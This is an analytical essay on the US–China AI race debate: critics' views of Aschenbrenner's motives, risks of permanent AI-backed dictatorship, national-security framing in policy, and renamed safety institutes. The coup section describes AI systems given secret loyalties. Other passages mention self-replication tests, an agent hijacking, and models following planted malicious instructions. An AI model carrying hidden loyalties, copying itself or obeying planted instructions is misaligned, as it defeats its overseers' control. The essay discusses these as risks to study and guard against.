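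Drexel's second account concerns encoded values, which developers build into a technology. Chinese regulations require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and the state spends tens of billions of dollars a year on tools and standards that suit it. American efforts are weaker and less deliberate. Drexel thinks American AI may erode American values, because it helps people make deepfakes, target political manipulation at individuals and amplify extreme material. American companies also helped build China's surveillance system.

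The values built into a technology do not always last. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but the Chinese Communist Party turned its part of the network into a tool for censorship and surveillance. Being made by Americans might likewise not be enough to keep a superintelligence liberal.

Encoding values is also awkward for a pluralist. If a billion people ask the same American chatbot for moral advice, they may come to think more alike, even if the advice is good. A developer could instead train the system to present serious disagreements fairly and let communities adjust it to their own traditions. The system would still need a few fixed limits, for example to prevent a community from using it to spy on its members.

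The third possibility is emergent control regimes, which are rules and institutions that rivals build up over time, like the treaties and inspections of the nuclear age. A shared regime does not need a single winner, so it could preserve variety among countries. But Drexel also likes such regimes because they can help America compete. He notes that President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953 made the United States look responsible and drew the Soviet Union into costly reactor-building abroad.

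Drexel wants a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. His own aim seems partly missionary and partly national. Shen and Kessler are closer to the national aim than their title suggests, since they spend much of their report on which values will help a country win. They argue, for example, that America's diverse population gives its companies better data, whereas a pluralist would want to protect diversity even if it made the models worse.

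### Why a dictatorship might never end

Pluralists who support an American lead do so mainly because they fear that a dictatorship could otherwise use superintelligence to make itself permanent, which would end the competition between values.

Tyrannies have ended in several ways. Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed within days. Francisco Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections less than two years later. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The obedient robots Aschenbrenner describes would not change sides, and AI that detected disloyalty early would stop most conspiracies before the robots had to fight them. AI could also help a ruler live longer than Franco did, or keep enforcing his instructions after his death. If AI also gave him a decisive military advantage, foreign armies would be no threat.

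Rulers have also needed their subjects' work. A government that depends on taxes and skilled labour has some reason to keep people healthy and educated, and workers can strike. If machines did all the work, a ruler could ignore a general strike and would lose little by letting people starve.

To use invented numbers, suppose a dictatorship normally has a 2% chance of ending each year, and so about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 99% chance of lasting a century and a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. It could then rule everyone whom people alive today could care about, even if it eventually ended.

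The argument has gaps. A dictator would need AI that stays loyal for centuries, through many upgrades, which is a harder alignment problem than making it follow orders this year. If he failed, the result could be loss of control instead of permanent tyranny. The people around him might also fight over who inherits control of the robots. And if nuclear deterrence survives, as Fearon expects, one permanent dictatorship need not rule the whole world. Other countries could keep their own institutions, although people inside the dictatorship would have little hope.

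### How bad would a Chinese-led future be?

Aschenbrenner bases his case against the Chinese Communist Party on its actions and stated aims. It detained a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed Hong Kong's freedoms, monitors its citizens through their phones and DNA, and threatens to conquer and "reeducate" Taiwan. Police have summoned parents in China because their children attended protests abroad. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. He thinks the history of such governments makes relying on that a terrible gamble.

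An Australian who supports an American lead tried to check whether this preference was more than cultural familiarity. In an analysis for fellow effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, the writer asked what life would be like for the vast numbers of people who might live in a future led by the Party, and reached less bleak answers than Aschenbrenner did.

A government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to punish dissent. If small drones could stop any violent uprising, it might let people say what they liked. The writer was not confident about this, because entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed and free speech is worth less when it can change nothing. Superintelligence might also make central planning work well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine and tens of millions of deaths. On balance, the writer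 tentatively expected most people to live fairly well.

The writer gives present persecution surprisingly little weight, because trillions of people may live in the future and few of them would belong to today's minorities, who might by then have been forced to assimilate or left out of the settlement of space. But if the Party destroyed Uyghur and Tibetan culture, their absence would be one of the things wrong with that future. The writer acknowledges that someone who values diversity or human rights for their own sake would judge that future much more harshly.

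The writer's main worry is that a country run by a few Party leaders might provide decent lives but stop learning. Liberal societies, in the writer's view, have led in extending moral concern to women, ethnic minorities and animals, and are more likely to discover that today's beliefs are wrong. The writer blames China's system of government rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that cultural heritage and has become a liberal democracy.

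This affects v, the value of a rival-led future in the earlier numerical example. If a decent future is half as good as an excellent one, v is 0.5. If an excellent future would be a hundred times better, v is 0.01, even though people live well in both. A utilitarian who thinks the best futures are far better than decent ones can therefore reach nearly the same number as Aschenbrenner without expecting people to be miserable in a rival-led future. Someone who thinks a safe and comfortable life for everyone is most of what matters will put v much higher.

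The comparison also requires estimating what America would do with victory, and the excellent future is only a possibility there too. One commenter pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, and feared that groups who hold it could break away and use powerful AI to govern their own colonies. Researchers replied with an online survey in which about 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed endless extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans. They warned that such surveys are unreliable on abstract questions. I doubt we can infer much about either government from the gap, but it is alarming that so many people in both countries chose those answers.

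On present evidence, an American-led future looks more likely to stay open to correction, because Americans can still vote out their leaders, publish criticism and sue the government. That advantage depends on elections, a free press and independent courts surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

### One state as the guardian of variety

Aschenbrenner trusts competition, but wants one country or alliance to become too strong for anyone to compete with. Other societies would then keep their different values only because the winner allowed it. He can answer that competition would continue inside the United States, between parties, states, companies and churches, and that a world of several equally matched superpowers might destroy itself.

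His offer of noninterference protects a different kind of variety. It would let China, Iran and the United States each keep their own system, but would not help a dissident in China or Iran. If pluralism matters because people need to be able to correct errors, a hundred different dictatorships that could never change would be only somewhat better than one, in that people who could emigrate would have a choice.

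A free country also faces a growing risk if it can become a dictatorship but cannot easily recover from one. Let a be the yearly chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship, and b the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes free. If both chances stay constant, the country will in the long run be a dictatorship for a share a/(a + b) of the time. With invented values of 0.5% for a and 2% for b, that share is 20%. If AI lowers b to 0.01% and leaves a unchanged, the share rises to 98%. To bring it back down to 20%, the country would have to reduce a to 0.0025%.

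The argument from permanent dictatorship gives Americans a strong reason to keep superintelligence from Xi Jinping. It gives them an equally strong reason to make sure that no American president could use it the way Xi might, which would require making American institutions far more secure than they have ever needed to be.

### Seizing power inside a democracy

A coup usually needs many helpers, some of whom may refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle even in an established democracy. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

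Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which might go undetected while governments and armies came to depend on them. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The plotters in the last two cases would not need to hold public office.

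Aschenbrenner's plan could make some of this easier, because it would put the best systems in a few closely guarded places. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his answer that American checks and balances have held "for over 200 years and through crazy technological revolutions". Dubach also notes the tension between Aschenbrenner's dislike of heavy government involvement and his expectation that the state will absorb the leading companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

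The 200-year record is real, but those checks did not protect enslaved people for the first 76 years of the Constitution. The record also depended on officials who could refuse orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped lead to Nixon's resignation. If AI systems had held all three jobs and Nixon had controlled their training, he might have faced no refusals.

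Developers could train such systems to refuse illegal orders, which might make them more reliable than some human officials. But whoever trains the systems would decide what counts as illegal, so outsiders would need to check the training. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and stronger government oversight of AI projects. They also want projects to share their best systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

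Audits fit easily into a national security programme, since the government would also want to know if a foreign agent had tampered with its AI. Sharing access is harder, because every additional group could leak to China. Congress, the courts and allied governments could perhaps use the systems inside secure sites without receiving copies of the weights. That would take time to arrange, and officials who think a month's delay could decide the race may not want to wait.

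### People who have not agreed

About 96% of people are not American, so they cannot vote for the president who would control an American superintelligence. Nobody has asked whether they want the United States to enforce safety rules on them either. Their lack of a say hardly matters if the aim is national, but it is a serious objection to anyone who claims to act for everybody.

Supporters of an American lead can reply that the alternatives also lack consent. A Chinese lead would affect the roughly 83% of people who live outside China without their consent, and people in China cannot vote the Party out. No one has asked the world's population whether companies should keep building AI or whether governments should stop them. Since every option affects people who did not choose it, perhaps the best test is what people would accept if they did not know which country they would be born in. Many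 would probably prefer a powerful democracy to a powerful dictatorship, though many would also prefer that neither could dominate them.

Some people may not want American institutions. Shen and Kessler cite a survey by the consulting firm Edelman in which 91% of Chinese respondents said they trusted their government in 2022, compared with 37% of Americans. Respondents in a police state may not answer freely, but some of that trust is probably sincere. A missionary would think these people mistaken, while a pluralist would want them to be able to hear criticism of their government and change their minds. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would not guarantee that they could.

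The United States could get closer to consent by sharing control before it wins. An alliance of democracies that included India would represent far more people than America alone, since India has almost 18% of the world's population. But members would need real power, such as the right to block certain uses of the system, because their membership would be mostly nominal if Washington could overrule them at will. Even then, Chinese citizens would have no voice in the alliance, and the Communist Party would speak for them in any negotiations.

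Futerman adds that even American democracy does not represent most of the beings whose welfare matters. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and neither country gives animals any say. According to the Australian analysis, Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, although American factory farming is awful too. A victory for American values could be a disaster for most of the creatures it affected if the victorious government spread today's farming methods to other planets.

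Digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious, could one day outnumber people and animals, though nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If each of them had a vote, a company could copy a loyal system a billion times before an election. But without any protection, an owner could make a billion minds suffer and defend it as his own way of life. A pluralist would therefore have to limit what people may do to minds that cannot object, while still unsure which minds can suffer.

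## How critics describe the motive, and what the evidence shows

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on 15 July 2024, Futerman writes that Aschenbrenner is "seemingly" not a pure nationalist but believes that American values must "win" the future. He adds that Aschenbrenner probably sees this as protecting the whole world.

Futerman quotes a harsher judgment from an unnamed scholar, who said that Aschenbrenner could have made a large impact or a positive one, and "chose to make a large impact". Neither offers evidence that Aschenbrenner saw himself as making that choice. One commenter on Futerman's essay suspected Aschenbrenner of trying to make his forecast come true, citing a burst of praise on launch day that looked coordinated and hints that people who believed the forecast could join a small elite and get rich. Someone else replied that Aschenbrenner was making factual claims, and that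 critics should say which were false. Another reader thought Aschenbrenner sincerely considered China a bigger threat than the intelligence explosion.

### What the words show

Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's essay, which gives some indication of its emphasis. Aschenbrenner mentions humanity about once every 27 pages, so he was probably not writing mainly for readers who already think in terms of humanity as a whole. But Futerman did not count the same words in an essay by someone who wants a global treaty, so it is hard to say how unusual these numbers are. He also left three of the seven uses of "existential" unclassified. Depending on how those three are classified, between one and four of the seven refer to AI's danger to humanity, and the rest refer to the race with China.

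The counts of "humanity" and "existential" also miss dangers that Aschenbrenner describes in other words. In his chapter summaries, which appear in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he warns that a failure to manage alignment "could easily be catastrophic" and asks whether the free world will "avoid self-destruction along the way".

Dubach quotes Aschenbrenner telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the stakes will be "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives", and the world order for the next century. That list does not include human survival. It is one sentence from a long interview, but it is better evidence for Futerman's reading than any count.

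Aschenbrenner's worry about the theft of an automated AI researcher is more ambiguous. Futerman takes it to mean that Aschenbrenner sees China, rather than the intelligence explosion, as the threat. But someone who feared the explosion itself might also worry about a careless government getting the means to start one.

The reader who answered Futerman said that Aschenbrenner specifically disavows the motive Futerman gives him. In the passage, Aschenbrenner writes "I don't just worry about dictators getting superintelligence because 'our values are better'", then argues that nobody knows which values are right. With the word "just", he denies only that better values are his sole reason for worrying. The reader therefore overstated the denial, although Futerman did leave out the pluralist part of the motive.

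### Whether the motive matters

Futerman replied that the effects would be the same whatever the motive. He also doubted that the distinction mattered much, since Aschenbrenner himself conflates freedom with American dominance.

Good intentions do not make a policy safe, but a motive helps predict what people will do when national interests conflict with humanity's, which can happen long before anyone wins the AI race. Suppose an American AI system designs a cheap, fast defence against engineered viruses. Publishing the design would protect people everywhere, including in China, but keeping it secret would give Washington something to bargain with. Someone who wanted an American lead in order to protect everyone would normally publish the design unless it also helped attackers, while someone who wanted American power might keep it secret.

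Futerman's original essay gives a stronger answer, which is that Aschenbrenner hopes to influence people whose chief concern is the nation. Aschenbrenner would not run the government project he predicts. A president and defence officials would decide whether to publish the design, so their motives matter more than his. His hopes for pluralism would protect people abroad only if those officials shared them or the law required them to act accordingly. The reader's defence is therefore less reassuring, even if it is right about Aschenbrenner.

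### Profit and protection from rules

In *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, published by Tech Policy Press, Povolny (2025) writes that profit is the real motive behind the "so-called arms race". She describes an arrangement that benefits both AI executives and the Trump administration. Her first example is Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at the military contractor Palantir, who told Wall Street analysts that America was at war with China and in an AI arms race. Investors in a military contractor could take that as good news. But Sankar may also believe it, and Povolny gives little direct evidence about what he or other executives think.

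*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes in much more detail how technology companies have used the story of a race. Transformer, which Hashim edits, published an article based largely on this research. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The website claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

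Military contractors had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI training, both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and in 2022 Scale received a deal worth $249 million. The article does not show that these appeals won the contracts.

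The closest thing to direct evidence of a motive concerns Sam Altman. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one person's judgement, reported at third hand, but that person had heard the pitch.

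Other critics mainly show that companies benefit. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that many prominent promoters of the race stand to gain through investments, looser rules and influence. He adds that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used security language in policy submissions to the government.

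People who profit may still believe what they say, and Transformer grants that some are "true believers". In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) writes that companies selling services for geopolitical conflict, and their investors, are probably driven by profit. But she finds in the early writings of Altman and Dario Amodei a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game and that the main threat is an adversary winning it. Her view of Altman seems to conflict with the official's, though people can believe in something and still exaggerate to sell it.

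*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, uses "AI nationalism" partly for the suggestion that AI upholds a nation's ideals. Altman linked American values to unrestricted AI development by talking about small businesses. The study describes this as contradictory, since the most powerful technology companies buy AI start-ups or hire away their staff. Politicians with nothing to sell also use patriotic language about AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, suggested that using AI might be a protected form of free expression.

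Aschenbrenner also has a financial reason to want the build-out and to oppose a long pause. Transformer reports that his hedge fund was said to manage more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres, the same things he urges the country to build in his essay. These investments are also some evidence that he believes his forecasts, because the fund could lose a lot if AI stalled. But an investor could buy the same shares without caring whether America, China or humanity benefits, so the fund is almost no evidence of which of them Aschenbrenner puts first.

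### Language that officials listen to

Some people may talk about China because officials ignore talk of extinction. Werner thinks invoking rivalry with China is essentially the only way left to get both American parties to support government spending on AI, and that the same rhetoric made investments in climate policy possible. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about what she called an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

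People rarely admit to using this tactic, but one of Futerman's readers came close. The reader was increasingly siding with Aschenbrenner because political opposition to sensible measures seemed too strong. JD Vance appeared to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause, and national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to change that. The reader wanted to reach those officials without necessarily calling for an AI Manhattan Project, but expected the outreach to lead "more or less inevitably" to that. Futerman answered, as he had about treaties, that these were not the only two options.

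The tactic also has a practical problem, because officials may remember the stated reason and forget the real one. A campaigner who wins chip controls by warning about China is in a weak position if a president decides that selling chips is a better way to beat China. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover. It also decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which angered national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The announcement about the more powerful H200 followed on 9 December (Babic and Wong, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, 2026).

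There is no good evidence that Aschenbrenner uses security language as a tactic. For it to be a tactic, he would have to fear AI much more than he fears China and be hiding this from officials, and no one in the exchange with Futerman shows both.

### Security as a cover for regulation

Some conservatives suspect that people worried about AI are looking for an acceptable excuse to regulate American companies. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin accuses effective altruists of using fear of extinction to promote licences, bureaucratic oversight and global agreements. He thinks these would slow American companies while China surged ahead. He also claims that a fellow funded by the movement devised Blumenthal's licensing proposal, and that the proposal would have let large AI companies shut out smaller ones.

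Erwin's complaint is about talk of extinction, so it does not show that anyone uses national security as a cover. A better case for that suspicion would start with the October 2022 chip controls. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, among the officials behind them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, funded two of the research organisations that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking about AI.

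These connections show that people worried about catastrophe helped to shape security policy, but not that anyone disguised a wish to regulate. Anyone who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance had an honest security reason to restrict China's access to chips. The controls would also be a poor way to disguise domestic regulation, because they do not require American developers to test their models.

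The suspicion fits Aschenbrenner poorly. He says proposals to pause AI "are clearly not the way", and he wants an enormous expansion of computing power. Opponents of SB 1047 also warned about China, but to stop a safety law. People use national security language to argue both for and against regulation, so it is a poor guide on its own to what they want.

### Positions that cost something

We learn more about a speaker's sincerity when they take a position that goes against their own interests. Suppose you think someone is equally likely to be sincere or purely self-interested. If 90% of both kinds of people would make an argument that benefits them, hearing it should not change your estimate. But if 50% of sincere people and only 10% of self-interested people would take a particular position against their interests, seeing someone take it should raise your estimate that they are sincere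 from 50% to 83%. These numbers are invented, and most people have mixed motives, but the example shows why arguments that suit the speaker are such weak evidence for or against sincerity.

To count as evidence of sincerity, a loss must also be one the speaker chose. Aschenbrenner lost his job because OpenAI dismissed him, not because he chose to leave. *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, reports that the US government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls on 12 June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a government letter that required a licence before the company could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The government later removed the controls. A company that encourages officials to treat AI as a security matter cannot choose which restrictions they will impose. But Anthropic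 did not choose these restrictions, so they are not evidence of its sincerity.

Anthropic's motive for supporting chip controls is harder to judge. Jared Whitely, a former Senate and White House staff member, writes in RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* that selling chips to China "isn't bad for the country or the future of humanity. It's bad for Anthropic." He argues that Anthropic does not want American companies to earn money in China that they could spend on research. This explanation is odd because Anthropic needs chips and would benefit if their makers improved them. A stronger charge is that controls hold back Chinese developers whose models compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic does have that interest, but a company that sincerely feared a Chinese lead would support the same controls.

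Whitely himself supplies some evidence against a purely commercial motive. He complains that Amodei attacked the president's chip policy at Davos, comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and that Anthropic barred federal contractors from using its technology for law enforcement. A company that cared only about government business would have had good reason to avoid both actions. The evidence is moderate, because these actions might still help Anthropic with employees or with customers who dislike the administration. Anthropic has also dropped its pledge to pause, which could have become very expensive to keep.

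Nvidia, which would sell more chips without export controls, calls them "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The argument may still be right. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, also thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

Meta funded an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the AI race and opposed a "patchwork" of state laws. Yet a trade association that represents Meta has opposed tighter chip controls, and Werner wrote in 2024 that Meta gave China a foundation to build on by regularly releasing the weights of advanced models. Meta could answer that open American models spread American influence. Meta did not give anything up to hold China back in any of these cases, though this does not show what its executives believe.

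One proposal in Aschenbrenner's essay, a six-month pause, might hurt him financially, because a fund that owned chip and data centre companies could lose money during it. But recommending a future pause costs him nothing today. It would be much better evidence of his motive if he argued for the pause when the time came, while his fund stood to lose from it.

Critics should face the same test. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the article's writer works. The writer still names the foundation among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race. Criticising a funder is risky, so this is a good reason to think the writer is sincere. But sincere writers can be wrong, so it is not evidence that China isn't racing.

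## What the national security approach has done to AI safety policy

The people who urged governments to treat AI as a security matter have largely succeeded, but it is hard to tell which of the policies adopted since then they caused. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his officials have since defended light regulation as a way to beat China. But the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. That passage said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and it did not mention China.

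The order's main rule for developers, which made companies report on their largest training runs, did depend on a national security law. Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Congress had passed no AI safety law he could use instead. The rule ended when the presidency changed hands.

### What security concerns have brought

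Government testing is probably the best result so far. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, to see how much the models could help with hacking or dangerous biology. Companies also need governments' help to find out whether a model gives away nuclear bomb designs, because much of what governments know about nuclear weapons is classified. In September 2025 the American testers reported that they had found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

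These tests mostly address the threat of a criminal, terrorist or hostile state using the model. The remedy is to change the model or its safeguards, which helps people everywhere. But tests of what a model can do for an attacker may miss what it would do without being asked.

Governments have done less to protect model weights from rivals than their language suggests. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. California, by contrast, passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights. The law is about catastrophic risk and also covers models that escape their developer's control.

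Chip export controls also treat a rival as the threat, and they seem to have made talks on AI harder without making agreement impossible. When American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about the restrictions. Six months later, Biden and Xi Jinping still agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of the launch decision, and a weaker state that was falling behind might be tempted to do something similar with AI.

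The controls have also produced tools that could serve other purposes. Chips that reveal their location would help officials catch smugglers, and treaty inspectors could use the same feature. The June 2026 order that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed that export law can limit the distribution of models as well as chips. But export law restricts a model based on who receives it, and a model that is likely to escape control is just as dangerous with an American customer as with a foreign one.

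Security concerns have made senior officials pay attention too. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC interviews, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, calling Mythos "a separate national security moment". He said in May that the whole government was dealing with it because the model was so good at finding and patching software vulnerabilities. The danger he described came from the model's abilities, regardless of who used them.

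### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In June Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the name, but only Britain replaced it with "security".

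| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main threats named | chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign AI systems |
| Work dropped or played down | bias and freedom of speech | safety and fairness as research aims |
| Loss of control | kept, with new funding | missing from the new list of tasks, though related research returned in July |

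The British institute kept working on loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as renting servers and obtaining its own weights. In July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also continued some of its work on AI's effects on society, and its researchers helped run a study of political persuasion by AI that had nearly 77,000 participants.

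The new name probably didn't cause this. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and largely the same people carried on with the same research. British policy was weaker on legislation. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to pass binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it still hadn't introduced a bill when it renamed the institute. Ministers also wanted investment and good relations with Trump, so the delay is weak evidence that security language stopped the bill.

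Lutnick was much more hostile to the old mission. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and some conservatives had the same suspicion about people worried about extinction. In his account, the institute's conversion was partly a reaction against earlier uses of security language. WIRED had reported in March that new instructions for the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness.

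The American centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with hacking, but loss of control is difficult to demonstrate safely before it happens, so a centre that waits for a demonstration could start too late.

The centre also became responsible for assessing foreign AI. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This safety research was useful to anyone considering DeepSeek. But in the same report the centre measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority. A centre with this mission has less reason to publicise cases where a Chinese model is safer.

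### The Action Plan and the companies' advice

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Its main reason for moving fast is competition with a rival. The plan directs agencies to look for rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI regulations when they award federal AI funding.

The plan still contains a good deal that safety researchers had wanted. It calls for the new centre to test leading models for national security risks, for tighter screening of DNA orders, and for research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and control. The plan justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, so the threat here is the AI itself. This reasoning allowed research related to loss of control back into policy. But military usefulness is a narrow reason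 to fund it, because a commander may lose interest once a system reliably carries out orders, even if nobody knows how it would behave with much greater abilities.

In March, OpenAI had warned the administration of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google had written that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records. Both wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. Anthropic also wrote to the administration about national security, but to ask for government testing of models, stronger chip controls and better protection of AI companies against spies.

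The plan gave each company something, but that does not prove that their submissions shaped it. Trump had made global dominance the official aim of AI policy in January, two months before they wrote, so the companies may have described what they already wanted in the new government's language.

### Does security language defeat regulation?

Law professor Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks national security language has done real damage. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained in AI development does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Officials who believe this would see a safety rule as helping the enemy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and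 surveillance.

The best test case is the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California then passed its safety law, and New York followed in December. That same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Warnings about China helped bring the ban close to passing, but they did not persuade most Republican senators, many of whom cared more about children's safety online or their own states' powers.

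Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. He finds three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice and rejects all three.

Abiri first questions the assumption that speed produces a lasting lead. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure comes from a ranking of which chatbot answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence of which country could automate AI research first. Rapid copying weakens the case for racing, but it is also a problem for Abiri's argument because it suggests that national rules are not enough. If a Chinese company releases a model that can help make a biological weapon a few months after American models gain that ability, American rules delay the danger by only those months.

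Supporters of deregulation also assume that rules slow companies down. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But emission standards pushed companies towards a product people wanted to buy. A test for dangerous behaviour might only delay a release, though it can be worth doing even if it makes nobody money.

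The remaining assumption is that speed makes a country safer overall. Abiri borrows a timetable from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and argues that removing safeguards worsens the dangers at each stage. The near-term dangers are cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, small groups could get help with biological weapons, and eventually companies could build AGI that nobody can control. All of these dangers give a government national security reasons to regulate its own companies.

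Abiri's own argument therefore shows that security language doesn't have to defeat regulation, as long as officials fear something more than coming second.

### Safety standards in the armed forces

Moving too fast is a more immediate danger in the military, where a faulty system can kill people on its first day of use. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race is lowering standards that survived the Cold War. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry.

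Their historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr helped found modern risk analysis, in which analysts try to determine how safe is safe enough. He proposed that nuclear power should never expose anyone to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He suggested 1 in 100 million as a design target. In a population of 340 million, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target about three.

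The upper limit was not especially strict, but it was useful because it gave engineers something to measure against and the public something to dispute. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risk and elected governments should decide how much to accept. He worked during a nuclear arms race and supported the bombing of Japan, so an arms race need not rule out explicit limits.

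According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and AI safety organisations now do both jobs and have changed the meaning of established terms. In engineering, safety means preventing a particular system from causing harm in the setting where people use it. In AI, it often means alignment or good results on general tests. A model could score well on those tests and still be unfit to help choose targets, because nobody has measured how often it makes mistakes at that task.

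Khlaaf and Myers West argue that competition with a rival is an excuse for lower safety standards, and that the real threat is unreliable AI systems. They also blame fear of existential risk for the lower standards. This is less convincing, because few people who want to slow AI down out of that fear would want to rush an untested model into a weapon.

The usual reply is that rivals will deploy AI anyway. The Pentagon came close to making this argument official policy in January 2026, when it wrote in its AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. This is the strongest evidence for Khlaaf and Myers West's thesis, although engineers can keep running safety tests under a strategy that calls for speed. Showing that standards have actually fallen would require an example of a system that went into service after failing a test it would once have had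 to pass.

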